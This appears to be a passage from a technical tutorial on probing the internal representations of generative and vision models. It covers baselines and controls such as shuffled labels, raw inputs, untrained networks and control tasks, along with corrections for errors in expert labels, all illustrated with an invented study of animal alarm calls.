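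For the shuffled-label control, the laboratory reassigns the labels at random, repeats the whole procedure, including any choice of latents or layers, and records the score. It does this perhaps 1,000 times. If nothing leaks, the scores centre on chance, and their spread shows how much a probe's score can vary by luck. This control would have exposed the leaky selection of latents described earlier, because the probe would have scored about 90% on random labels too.

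Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) ran this control in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?*, which probed three video diffusion models for quantities such as speed and gravity in simulated clips. With shuffled targets, the average R² was −0.056. It is slightly below zero because a probe fitted to noise predicts the quantities in new clips a little worse than always guessing the average would.

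The result also depends on which labels are shuffled. In the earlier example, eight lookouts make most of the alarm calls, and the data are split by recording. If the laboratory shuffles labels across all recordings, balanced accuracy falls to 50%, which makes the probe's 87.5% look excellent. If it shuffles labels only within each animal, every lookout keeps its 100 alarm labels, and a probe that recognises voices still scores 85.6%, so at most about two points of the original score need an explanation other than voice recognition.

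Some researchers replace the codes with random numbers instead of shuffling the labels. *Geometry Without Coordinates* (2026) does this for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. Probes on the model's activations reached an overlap score (the shared area of predicted and true regions, divided by their combined area) of about 0.36 to 0.65, while probes on Gaussian noise with the same number of dimensions levelled off near 0.08. The probes were trained and scored on the same sample, so this control tested whether they could simply memorise it. However, a higher score than noise does not show whether training the model mattered, because even an untrained network's output contains a great deal of information about the picture, while Gaussian noise contains none.

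### The raw input

The laboratory can fit the same linear probe to the sound's spectrogram, which records the energy at each pitch and moment. A spectrogram has thousands of entries, so the probe might overfit and make the baseline look worse than it is. Principal component analysis avoids this by replacing the entries with the 64 weighted sums that preserve the most variance, which gives the probe as many inputs as it had with the latent code.

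Probes on raw inputs can be hard to beat. Kutluozen and colleagues probed for the positions of people and animals in cartoon scenes. A probe on the pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels reached an R² of 0.995, while one on the features of DINOv3, a large pretrained image encoder, reached 0.91. Position is close to linear in pixels when each figure keeps to its own lane. A high score for such a concept isn't evidence that the encoder is good, though a lower one isn't a serious fault either.

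The use of an input baseline with diffusion models has led to a dispute. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) probed video diffusion models for whether a clip was physically possible. These models work on a compressed version of the clip, the latent of a separate VAE. Linear probes on the internal activations of one model, WAN, averaged 81.27% over two benchmarks, while probes on the VAE latent scored 50%, which is chance. They concluded that the latent carries no physical signal and that the diffusion model constructs this signal itself.

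The activations cannot contain more information about the clip than the model's inputs do, by the data processing inequality. Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, computed one fixed quantity from the VAE latent, the absolute change from frame to frame. On one of the two benchmarks, a linear probe on this quantity and the latent together picked the possible clip out of a pair 79.6% of the time. Linear probes on the latent alone reached 54.4% at best, which is within the range expected by chance, since one run in twenty with shuffled labels reached 56.7%. So the latent did contain the signal, but in a form that a linear probe could not use. When each clip had to be judged alone, as in the 81.27% figure, Ghorbani's probe scored only 62.1%. The diffusion model may still make plausibility much more accessible, but comparing it with a chance-level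 baseline exaggerated its contribution.

Ghorbani also compared activations with a model's output, using diffusion models that turn a sentence into a few seconds of human movement. Such a model estimates the finished motion at every denoising step. A fifth of the way through denoising, linear probes predicted the balance of the final motion with an R² of 0.84 from the best layer and 0.72 from the estimate, so the layer seemed to hold information that the estimate lacked. Ghorbani then allowed nonlinear probes, tuned the probes for the layer and the estimate equally carefully, and gave the estimate's probe physical quantities computed from the estimate. The R² was then 0.86 from the layer and 0.89 from the estimate, and adding the layer to the estimate increased R² by 0.000.

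A null result like that could come from an insensitive test, so Ghorbani planted an artificial signal in the activations, worth 0.005 in R², and the same procedure detected it. The null result had one real exception. The layers raised the score from 0.35 to 0.43 for predicting how fast a jumping body would fall, but most of that advantage had gone by 60% of the way through.

The amount of training data can reverse such comparisons. With only 25 training prompts, computing the balance from the estimate beat every trained probe because it required almost no fitting. A laboratory with few labelled animals should therefore run its controls at several training-set sizes.

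### The same architecture with random weights

To find out what training contributed, the laboratory computes a code for every recording with a randomly initialised, untrained copy of the encoder. It then standardises these codes, chooses the penalty λ again and fits a new probe. Repeating this with several random initialisations is better than using only one.

As with any comparison of two models, the laboratory should analyse the differences between their scores within each animal. Suppose the trained encoder's probe gets 2, 6, 3, 8, 1, 7, 3, 2, 7 and 1 more recordings right than the untrained encoder's, out of 40 per animal. The average difference is 4 in 40, or 10 percentage points, with a t-interval of about 5 to 15 points. Treating the two accuracies as unrelated would give an interval that just includes zero.

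An untrained copy must contain nothing computed from data. Some networks have normalisation layers that store averages of the examples they have processed. Kutluozen and colleagues left these averages at their starting values in their random ResNet-50, rather than setting them from the evaluation images. This untrained network predicted the cartoon positions with an R² of 0.95, against 0.93 for the pretrained one.

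The untrained-model control is awkward to apply to a GAN. An untrained generator produces no recognisable faces, so searching for the latent code of a labelled photograph won't give a meaningful result. If the GAN has an encoder, one can randomise the encoder, but this tests the encoder more than the generator.

To run this control on a diffusion model, one simply passes the same noised inputs through a copy with random weights at the same timesteps. In their main results, Kneifl and colleagues compare activations with the model's input and with shuffled targets, but not with an untrained copy. At the cleanest setting, probes for gravity and launch angle scored 0.40 to 0.69 higher in R² on the activations than on the input. Both quantities depend on several frames, and even a random transformer mixes frames together, so an untrained copy might show part of that margin. Their results at the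 heaviest noise are harder to explain this way, because probes on the input were at chance while probes on the activations already recovered a rolling ball's speed and direction.

### A ceiling

To estimate how close 0.86 is to the best achievable score, the laboratory trains a whole network on the alarm labels of the 40 training animals and tests it on the same ten test animals. If this network scores 0.93, training without labels has closed 0.10 of the 0.17 gap between the untrained encoder and the supervised network.

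A network trained from scratch on only 8,000 labelled recordings may overfit and score below the probe, in which case its score is not a ceiling. Fine-tuning all the pretrained encoder's weights usually gives a more useful ceiling.

The labels themselves can also lower the highest achievable score. Ghorbani's measure of how fast a body falls varies even in recordings of real people jumping, and this variation would limit R² to between 0.81 and 0.91. Errors in expert labels have a similar effect.

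A supervised network can also reveal information that a linear probe misses. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) trained a small transformer to do division modulo 97, with a nonlinear network producing the answer from its last layer. The full model was about 95% accurate, but a linear probe on the same layer was only about 20% accurate. The linear probe did succeed in some runs, where the model happened to arrange its numbers in a circle. Saurez and colleagues argue that a feature must be linearly decodable if the model reads it out linearly, but need not be if the readout is nonlinear. A VAE's decoder is nonlinear, so by this argument a VAE need not encode concepts linearly.

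### Control tasks and selectivity

In language data the same words appear in the training and test sets, so a probe can score well by memorising each word's usual label. For example, "walk" is usually a verb, and a probe can learn to label its vector as a verb without using any grammatical information the model encodes.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much a probe can memorise. They give each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and apply it to every occurrence, whatever the sentence. "Walk" might always count as an adjective. Grammar is no guide to these labels, so the probe has to learn them word by word. Selectivity is then

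selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In the invented example, animals can play the part of words. The laboratory tosses a coin for each of the 50 animals, gives all of that animal's recordings the result as their label, and splits by recording. The balanced accuracies might be:

| Probe | Alarm labels | Coin-toss labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
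| Small neural network | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.03 |

The neural network scores two points higher on the real task, but it can learn arbitrary facts about individual animals almost as well, so its 0.90 is weaker evidence about alarm calls. A linear probe can have the same problem. If each animal's recordings formed a tight cluster, the probe would in effect have 50 points to separate in 64 dimensions, and by Cover's theorem it could fit any set of coin-toss labels. With a split by animal, every probe scores about 0.50 on the coin-toss labels because the test animals' labels are new, so the split already prevents the memorisation that the control task is meant to detect.

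Hewitt and Liang found a similar pattern in ELMo's first layer. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Dropout, the most popular way to restrain such probes, did not reliably raise selectivity. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised it to 16.6 and lowered accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points.

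They also ran an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's trained word vectors:

| Representation | Accuracy, linear probe | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 31.4 |

Judged by accuracy alone, ELMo's second layer barely improves on an untrained network with random weights. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that the untrained network leaves word identities easy to read, so the probe relies on them, while in the second layer it has to use something the model learned. They cite Zhang and Bowman, who instead separated trained from untrained networks by giving the probe fewer training examples. The untrained network still has a selectivity of 20.6, so a respectable value can evidently arise with little relevant training. That is a reason for caution when *Understanding AI from the Inside* takes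 high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel and colleagues object to the design of the control task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, which makes the task easier than real language. The task is also unlike real language in general, because the ideal solution is to memorise each word's label and guess the most common one for unfamiliar words. Pimentel and colleagues prefer to keep the real labels and measure how much a representation gains over a simpler control representation.

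The two criteria may differ little in practice. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that they have very similar errors if both use cross-entropy, the loss that probes minimise, instead of accuracy. The rank correlations between selectivity measured in accuracy and the gain measured in cross-entropy were only 0.09 to 0.16 across three languages. But the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion correlated no better, so the choice of score mattered about as much as the choice of criterion.

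A more damaging objection is that learning random labels depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially for all three of its probing methods when a random model replaced the trained one, so the trained representations evidently made the labels easier to memorise. Low selectivity may therefore reflect a representation that keeps words distinct rather than an overly powerful probe. Voita and Titov add that selectivity depends on tuning the probe, which their description lengths do not require. Control tasks are still used, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), which builds one for a newer part-of-speech dataset.

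### Why a random network can score well

Control tasks check whether the probe learns the concept itself rather than reading it from the latent codes. Kutluozen and colleagues instead examine whether a concept is linearly decodable simply because the encoder is wide.

Suppose a code consists of d random functions of the input, ψ₁(x), …, ψ_d(x), and that c(x) is the value of a concept. If the concept is smooth enough, one can write it as a weighted average over all the random functions that might have been drawn:

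c(x) = E[ β(ω) ψ_ω(x) ]

Here ω stands for the random weights that define one function, and β(ω) is the weight that this function gets in the average. A linear probe that gives function i the weight β(ωᵢ)/d computes the same average over a sample of d functions. Like the mean of any random sample, it approaches the true value as d grows. For n concepts, a total squared error of at most η is possible with probability at least 1 − δ once

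d ≥ n K² R² / (η δ)

K limits how large the random functions can get, and R measures how irregular the concepts are as functions of the input. With n = 2, K = 1, R = 2, η = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula gives 1,600 random functions. This bound is conservative, and far fewer may be enough.

The theorem guarantees that suitable probe weights exist, but not that anyone can find them from 400 labelled examples. R also depends on the concept. Loudness is a simple function of a recording, while "alarm call" might be so irregular that d would have to be enormous. Kutluozen and colleagues say that experiments are needed to determine whether real encoders are wide enough for the effect to matter.

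### A stricter definition and three diagnostics

Kutluozen and colleagues call an encoder a "linear world model" of a set of concepts if its code has the form

z(x) = W c̃(x) + μ + ε(x)

where c̃ holds the concept values, rescaled to have unit variance and no correlations, μ is a constant, and the residual ε is uncorrelated with the concepts. (They write z for the concepts; here it stays the code.) The average squared length of ε must be at most σ² times the sum of the squared entries of W, which is the variance that the concepts account for. With σ² = 0.1, the concepts explain at least 1/1.1, or 91%, of the code's variance. Linear decodability demands only that the concepts be readable somewhere in the code, however small their share.

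Their first diagnostic, reverse predictivity, measures this share by running the probe backwards. It predicts the code from the concepts:

R²_rev = 1 − E‖z − ẑ(c)‖² / E‖z − E[z]‖²

where ẑ(c) is the best linear prediction. Suppose two of 64 latents are exactly the two concepts, and the other 62 are unrelated to them and vary just as much. A forward probe then has an R² of 1, but the reverse R² is 2/64, or 0.03.

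No set of concepts can explain more variance than the same number of leading principal components. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances along the components in descending order, and the concepts have r independent dimensions, the ceiling is

C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

Dividing the reverse R² by its ceiling, C_r, gives the fraction of the attainable R² that was achieved. In the example with equal variances, the reverse R² and the ceiling are both 2/64, so the fraction is 1.

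The second diagnostic, spectral concentration, measures where in the code the concepts lie. It is the average proportion of variance in the r leading principal components that is linear in the concepts, with each component rescaled to the same variance. The third diagnostic, transfer, tests whether a forward probe fitted under one condition works under another, such as a different drawing style. If the encoder represents position itself, the probe's direction should still work.

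To see how these measures behave, Kutluozen and colleagues built a simulation in which the two concepts were the coordinates of a point in a square. They passed each point through 256 fixed random cosine functions and then through a neural network 1,024 units wide. They left some networks with random weights and trained others to predict the coordinates through a linear output, with or without weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

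| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | R² outside the probe's training range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.99 | 1.000 |
| Trained, without weight decay | 1.000 | 0.78 | 0.996 |
| Random | 1.000 | about 0.2 | 0.892 |

Forward probes cannot distinguish these networks, though their codes differ greatly. With weight decay, two principal components held 99.57% of the variance. Kutluozen and colleagues had expected a similar result, because weight decay penalizes reading a coordinate from a direction that barely varies. Without weight decay, the coordinates still came close to their ceiling of about 0.80, but a fifth of the variance lay elsewhere. Spectral concentration separated random from trained networks less clearly at this width, with the random network scoring 0.71 and the trained ones close to 1.

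### Results on pretrained vision encoders

The same authors then tested encoders trained on real images. Their main test set, SVG-World, contains the cartoon scenes mentioned above, with four people and two animals drawn in two styles from the same list of positions.

The untrained baseline depended heavily on the penalty λ. With a fixed penalty, DINOv3-B/16 predicted the 12 positions with an R² of 0.88, while an untrained copy scored 0.33. When cross-validation chose the penalty for each model, the scores were 0.91 and 0.66, so the apparent effect of training shrank from 0.55 to 0.25. The untrained features have 14 to 29 times less variance, so a fixed penalty constrains their probe more and can greatly exaggerate the effect of training.

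Reverse predictivity separated the two more sharply, with scores of 0.19 and 0.02, or 31% and 4% of their ceilings. All six transformers tested on SVG-World scored higher than their untrained copies on this measure, but none came close to a linear world model. Among the DINOv3 models, positions could be decoded better from the largest than from the smallest (0.91 against 0.86), but they accounted for a smaller share of the largest model's variance (0.17 against 0.26). Larger models may represent more things besides position.

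The test of transfer between drawing styles used DINOv3-B/16's features, averaged over the picture, and measured the correlation between predicted and true positions. On transfer, the correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the pretrained encoder and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained one. Training made much less difference for CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, with a transferred correlation of 0.34 after training and 0.31 before it.

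Some results reversed on simple pictures. On 3D Shapes, where each picture shows one object in a plain room, trained and untrained copies of DINOv3 both had a forward R² of 0.96, but the reverse R² was 0.67 for the untrained copy and 0.11 for the trained one. Raw pixels scored 0.84. Colour and size account for most of the variation in such pictures, so an encoder whose output stays close to its input scores well without having learned anything.

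On CelebA photographs, the 40 labels accounted for 28 to 36% of the ceiling in pretrained encoders and 7 to 11% in untrained ones. In one comparison, the forward R² was 0.39 for the pretrained encoder and 0.07 for the untrained one. However, the CelebA probes all used a fixed penalty, so that gap may be inflated, as the first gap measured on SVG-World was.

### What applies to generative models

None of these encoders is a generative model. They learned from labels, from captions or by matching different views of an image, so their scores don't estimate what a VAE or a diffusion model would get. The random-feature argument still applies to generative models, because it concerns any wide function of the input. It matters most for wide codes, such as the 32,768 numbers of a diffusion model's h-space, and less for a VAE with 64 latents.

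Anyone with labelled examples can also compute the three diagnostics on a generative model's codes, but the first two may be uninformative for a VAE, because training pushes the latents it uses towards equal variance and low correlation. If the variances were exactly equal and the correlations zero, then for uncorrelated concepts the reverse R² divided by its ceiling would equal the average forward R². There would also be no leading components to examine.

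Transfer doesn't have this problem, and Kneifl and colleagues tested a version of it on their video models. They fitted probes on one kind of scene, then changed the background, the object, the camera angle or the number of balls, and used ten clips to readjust only the scale and offset of the prediction. The median R² fell from 0.98 to 0.88 for Wan 2.1 and from 0.98 to 0.91 for CogVideoX-1.5. For Open-Sora 2.0 it fell from 0.84 to 0.30, although that model had matched the others on most quantities when the scene stayed the same and the noise was low. These results make it unlikely that the first two models' probes relied only on the look of particular scenes, but they don't show how well an untrained copy would transfer.

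Low scores on the diagnostics rule out only a code in which the chosen concepts are the dominant linear directions. A concept that follows a curve through the code scores low however faithfully the model represents it. So does a concept that is rarely active or lies along a direction with little variance, which could easily be true of an alarm call. The result also depends on how one converts the concepts to numbers. In two of six comparisons on simple benchmark images, changing the conversion reversed the ranking of the trained and untrained encoders.

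A linear probe can also fail on a code that is linear in its concepts. This happens under superposition, when a model represents more concepts than its code has dimensions and relies on few of them being present at once. Take a code with two latents and three concepts, at most one of which is present in any example. The first concept adds (1, 0) to the code, the second adds (0, 1) and the third adds (0.5, 0.5). You can then tell from an example's code which concept is present, if any. But (0.5, 0.5) is halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so any weighted sum of the latents gives the third concept the average of the values it gives the other two. No linear probe can therefore place the third concept above a cut-off and both of the others below it. A decoder that uses the fact that few concepts are present at once can still tell them apart, which is one argument for sparse autoencoders.

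## Correcting the score when some expert labels are wrong

All of these scores are calculated as if the expert labels were correct, but experts mishear faint calls and press the wrong key. The invented laboratory fits the probe to expert labels from 40 animals and scores it against expert labels from ten others. Mistakes in the training labels can make the probe worse, while those in the test labels change only its score.

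The kind of mistake the experts make also matters. Random errors don't depend on the recording, except perhaps on its true class. Systematic errors depend on something in the recording, such as its loudness, and a probe may be able to learn them.

### Random errors in the test labels

Let a be the probe's true accuracy and e the share of test labels that are wrong. With only two possible answers, the probe matches a label if both are right or both are wrong. If the two make their errors independently,

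observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

Suppose the laboratory's probe is really right 95% of the time, and the experts mislabel 10% of the alarm calls and 10% of the other calls in the balanced final test. The observed accuracy is then 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86, which is the score the laboratory got. The 400 recordings divide as follows:

| | Expert right | Expert wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 342 | 38 |
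| Probe wrong | 18 | 2 |

The probe matches 344 labels, and in 38 of the 56 mismatches it is the expert who is wrong.

If two experts each mislabel 10% of recordings, independently of each other, they agree on only 0.90² + 0.10² = 82% of recordings. The probe therefore agrees with an expert more often than a second expert would. A probe's score can exceed the agreement between experts, up to a limit here of 0.90, which a probe that is always right would get. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves this limit of 1 − e for any number of classes, provided that errors depend only on the true class and the right label remains the most common one in each class. Classifiers can be more accurate than their labels in practice too. According to Cormack and Kołcz, in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*,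 labels from users' feedback contain more errors than the best spam filters make, even filters trained on such labels.

Solving the formula for the true accuracy gives

a = (observed accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

and (0.86 − 0.10)/0.80 is 0.95, as it should be. Cannings, Fan and Samworth, in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, state the same relation in terms of error rates.

Dividing by 0.80 to correct the score also widens the confidence interval. The earlier interval of 0.78 to 0.94, based on differences between animals, becomes 0.85 to 1.05, though a score above 1 is impossible. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, calculated how many noisy test labels are as informative as one perfect label, and found the number surprisingly low for realistic error rates. In the invented example, it is about four if we treat the recordings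 as independent.

The corrected accuracy also depends heavily on e, the experts' error rate. It would be 0.90 if e were 5% and 1.00 if e were 14%, and at anything higher it would exceed 1. When e reaches 50%, the labels are no better than chance and the formula divides by zero.

The assumption of independence matters even more. With or without it, the true accuracy a equals the observed accuracy plus e minus 2b, where b is the share of recordings on which the probe and the expert are both wrong. If the observed accuracy is 0.86 and e is 0.10, the true accuracy is 0.96 if the probe and the expert are never wrong on the same recording, and 0.76 if the probe repeats all of the expert's mistakes. Assuming independence gives 0.95, which is close to the top of this range and so favours the probe. Lam and Stork also derive upper and lower bounds for the case without independence.

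### Random errors in the training labels

The simplest linear probe takes its weights from the difference between the average code of the alarm calls and the average code of the other calls. If a tenth of each labelled group really belongs to the other, this difference shrinks to 80% of its length but keeps its direction. The scatter in the averages stays about the same, so the laboratory needs roughly 1/0.8² = 1.56 times as many labels to determine the direction equally well. If 30% of the labels are wrong, it needs 6.25 times as many.

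Random errors can still put the cut-off in the wrong place. Cannings and colleagues studied linear discriminant analysis, a linear classifier that assumes the codes in each of two classes form a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread. If every label is equally likely to be wrong, the learned boundary is parallel to the correct one, but it generally shifts when one class is rarer. In one of their examples, 10% of the cases are positive and 30% of the training labels are wrong. The best possible error rate is 7.0%, but by their formula this classifier's error never falls below 8.6%, however many labels it is trained on. It then detects only 16% of the positive cases, compared with 46% for the best classifier. Its AUROC is unaffected because the ranking is the same, and a few trusted labels would be enough to reset the constant b.

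Wrong labels also make a probe less confident. *Robust Neural Network Classification via Double Regularization* (2021) proves, for a single input and under mild assumptions, that they always lead ordinary logistic regression to underestimate its weight. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* describes the effect on the odds r of a class, when a share δ of each class carries the wrong label:

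r* = (r + ε) / (εr + 1),  where ε = δ/(1 − δ)

If 10% of the expert labels are wrong, odds of 19 to 1 fall to about 6 to 1, so a probability of 0.95 becomes 0.86. A probability of 0.5 doesn't change, so 0.5 is still the right cut-off.

All this assumes that the probe has enough labels to average out the errors. Chen and colleagues give an example with eight points, where each label is wrong with probability 1/4. In their sample with one label per point, a classifier that fits every label copies the mistakes and is right on only 75% of the points. When they sample 32 labels, the most common label at each point is correct, so the best-fitting classifier gets every point right. A probe with 32,768 latents and 400 labels can also copy mistakes unless a strong penalty prevents this. The laboratory can choose the penalty by cross-validation on the noisy labels because, if errors are uniformly random,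 the setting with the highest accuracy on noisy labels also has the highest true accuracy.

Experts probably make most of their mistakes on difficult examples. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, imitated this with handwritten sixes and sevens, flipping labels more often near the boundary between the two digits. They first removed the digits nearest the boundary, which made the task easier than a real one. A linear classifier trained on these labels and scored on correct ones reached 98.7% with 16% of the training labels flipped, 94.5% with 30% and 68.7% with 45%.

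They also prove that noisy labels still give the right direction if the probability of the concept depends only on a weighted sum w·z and errors become rarer with distance from the boundary (subject to a condition on how the error rates of the two classes differ). The noisy labels then depend on the same weighted sum. If the errors depend on the example in some other way, a classifier of unlimited flexibility can still find the right boundary, as long as both classes have the same error rate at each point. A linear probe lacks that flexibility, so such errors can give it the wrong direction.

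Si, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can Accurate Models Be Learned from Inaccurate Annotations?*, measured how far wrong labels turn the main directions in the last layer's weights of an image classifier. They trained it on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, after randomly changing labels with probability p. Up to p = 0.1, the directions and the classifier's accuracy hardly changed. They also derived an upper limit on the angle by which the directions turn, and this limit grows with √p. Because the limit allows for any pattern of wrong labels, it does not shrink as more labels are added. It is therefore too pessimistic for random errors, which average out, unlike systematic ones.

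### A probe that has learned the experts' mistakes

Suppose, for simplicity, that the invented model's latents are independent standard normal variables, and that a recording is an alarm call exactly when latent 3 is positive. Latent 17 follows loudness. The experts are partly swayed by loudness, and they label a recording as an alarm when

z₃ + 0.325 z₁₇ > 0

The experts' boundary is tilted 18° from the correct one. The codes are spread evenly in every direction around zero, so the two boundaries give different labels to 18/180 = 10% of recordings.

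With enough labels, a linear probe learns the experts' rule. It then scores 1.0 against the experts' labels on held-out animals, although it is right about 90% of them. More labels from the same experts only make the estimate of the wrong direction more precise. A probe that uses latent 3 alone would always be right but would score 0.90, so the laboratory would choose the worse probe. Splitting the data by animal doesn't help, because the same experts labelled the animals in both sets.

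The correction for random errors gives the tilted probe an accuracy of (1.0 − 0.10)/0.80 = 1.125. An impossible value like this is a warning that the errors may not be independent. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) turns this kind of warning into a rule. It splits each example's annotators into two groups, computes a ceiling from one group's labels and scores the classifier against the other's. Under this rule, a score that exceeds the ceiling by more than the confidence interval allows is a sign of leaked labels, mismatched procedures or a ceiling set too low, rather than of superhuman performance. The check cannot detect a labelling habit that both groups share.

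The laboratory can check this by asking new experts to label the test recordings. If they also mislabel 10%, but at random, the tilted probe scores 0.82 against their labels and the probe on latent 3 still scores 0.90, so the scores rank the two probes correctly. But new experts who learned from the same field guide might also be swayed by loudness, so a different kind of measurement is safer, such as video showing whether a predator was nearby. Video has errors too, but they are unlikely to depend on how loud the call is.

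Evidence suggests that large image classifiers learn labelling mistakes. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) examined ten datasets that researchers had long used to compare models. An algorithm flagged labels that conflicted with a trained model's predictions, and five crowd workers reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of them in the two largest datasets. On average, the workers rejected the original label in 51% of the flagged cases. Northcutt and colleagues concluded that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, with estimates of 0.15% for MNIST, 0.54% for CIFAR-10, 1.35% for AudioSet (sound clips), 5.8% for ImageNet and 10.1% for QuickDraw (doodles). These are minimum figures because nobody reviewed the unflagged examples. The rate for CIFAR-10 is far too low to explain the gaps of 11 and 15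 points between linear and nonlinear probes described earlier.

Correcting the labels did not change how the models ranked on the whole test sets. On the mislabelled examples, however, larger models reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones and did worse against the corrected labels. On ImageNet, the smaller ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if the prevalence of mislabelled examples rose by 6%.

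Protein labels carry a similar risk. *Mining GO Annotations for Improving Annotation Consistency* (Faria, Schlicker and colleagues, 2012) analysed 7.3 million proteins with labels from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what proteins do. Software had inferred 99.4% of the labels, mostly by comparing sequences. The paper estimated from a manual check of 100 common sets of labels that 83% of protein functions had inconsistent labels. For example, some haemoglobins had the label "oxygen binding" and others did not. A protein model computes its codes from the same sequences, so a probe could score very well by learning the software's rules, including its mistakes.

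### AUROC and rare concepts

AUROC has a correction of its own. Let α be the share of recordings labelled "alarm" that are not alarm calls, and β the share of recordings labelled "other" that are. Pick one recording at random from each labelled group. With probability (1 − α)(1 − β) both labels are right, and the probe ranks the pair correctly as often as its true AUROC. With probability αβ both are wrong, and the true order is the reverse. Otherwise both recordings belong to the same class, and the probe has an even chance of ranking them as labelled. Adding up the three cases gives

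observed AUROC = (1 − α − β) × true AUROC + (α + β)/2

*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves this relation and the corresponding one for balanced accuracy. Both relations require that the label errors depend only on the true class.

In the balanced test, α and β are both 0.10, so a true AUROC of 0.98 appears as 0.88. The score falls much further when the concept is rare. Among all 10,000 recordings, the same experts would correctly label 900 of the 1,000 alarm calls but also mislabel 900 of the 9,000 other calls as alarms. Half of the "alarm" labels would be wrong, so α would be 0.50, while β would be only 100/8,200, or 0.012. The AUROC of 0.98 would appear as 0.73, and a balanced accuracy of 87.5% would appear as 68%. Selecting equal numbers of recordings labelled "alarm" and "other" would not solve the problem,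 because half of the selected "alarm" labels would still be wrong.

Under the formula, a probe with a higher true AUROC than another also has a higher expected score on noisy labels, so the laboratory can compare probes without knowing α or β. To find the best cut-off for F1, it generally needs to know more about the errors. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017) derive an equivalent correction in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* for cases where some labelled positives are wrong, which also covers positives that nobody has labelled. These corrections don't protect against systematic errors, such as those that would give the tilted probe a perfect AUROC against the experts' labels.

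### Ratings on a scale

Suppose the experts also rate the urgency of each call on a scale, and each rating is the true urgency plus a random error. The reliability of the ratings is the share of their variance that comes from true urgency. Random errors add to the squared prediction error and to the variance of the ratings, which leads to

observed R² = reliability × true R²

Even a perfect prediction can't have an R² above the reliability of the ratings, or a correlation with them above the square root of that reliability. If the reliability is 0.60, these limits are 0.60 and 0.77, and an observed R² of 0.48 would correspond to a true R² of 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80.

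Averaging several ratings raises the limits. If one rating has reliability r, the average of k independent ratings has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

which is 0.82 for three ratings when r is 0.60. The gain can be much larger if single ratings are poor. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) uses ratings of how safe pictures look to people, who disagree a great deal. The highest attainable correlation is 0.366 with one rating per picture, 0.780 with ten and 0.870 with twenty. The corresponding limits on R² are 0.13, 0.61 and 0.76, so someone who scored a probe against single ratings would think it useless even if it predicted the average opinion perfectly. Raters with a common bias cause the opposite problem. They agree with one another, so the estimated reliability comes out too high and the correction too small.

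### Estimating how often the experts err

Every one of these corrections needs an error rate or a reliability. The cheapest way to estimate an error rate is to have two experts label the same recordings. *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) gives their expected rate of disagreement, if their errors are independent and equally common in both classes, as e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁). A disagreement rate of 18% fits two experts who each make 10% errors, but it also fits one perfect expert and one who is wrong 18% of the time. A third expert resolves this. If A₁₂ is the rate of agreement between experts 1 and 2, then

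2A₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

and there are similar equations for the other two pairs. Suppose experts 1 and 2 agree on 86% of recordings, 1 and 3 on 81.5%, and 2 and 3 on 78%. Then (1 − 2e₁)² = 0.72 × 0.63/0.56 = 0.81, so expert 1 has an error rate of 5%. The other two have error rates of 10% and 15%.

Papers often report Cohen's kappa instead of plain agreement. It subtracts the agreement that two experts would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label:

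κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the balanced test, two experts with 10% errors agree on 82% of recordings, and chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.64. Across all 10,000 recordings they still agree on 82%, but each labels 18% of recordings as alarms, which raises chance agreement to 0.18² + 0.82² = 70.5%. Kappa falls to 0.39, although the experts are just as accurate. Kappa from one dataset is therefore a poor guide to error rates unless we know how common the concept is.

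The Dawid–Skene model, published in 1979 for clinicians who disagreed about patients, estimates the error rates and the true labels together. It allows each expert a different error rate for each class. A common way to fit it is:

1. Take the majority vote as a first guess at the true labels.
2. Estimate how often each expert is right on alarm calls and on other calls, and how common alarm calls are.
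3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each recording is an alarm call.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, weighting by these probabilities, until the numbers settle.

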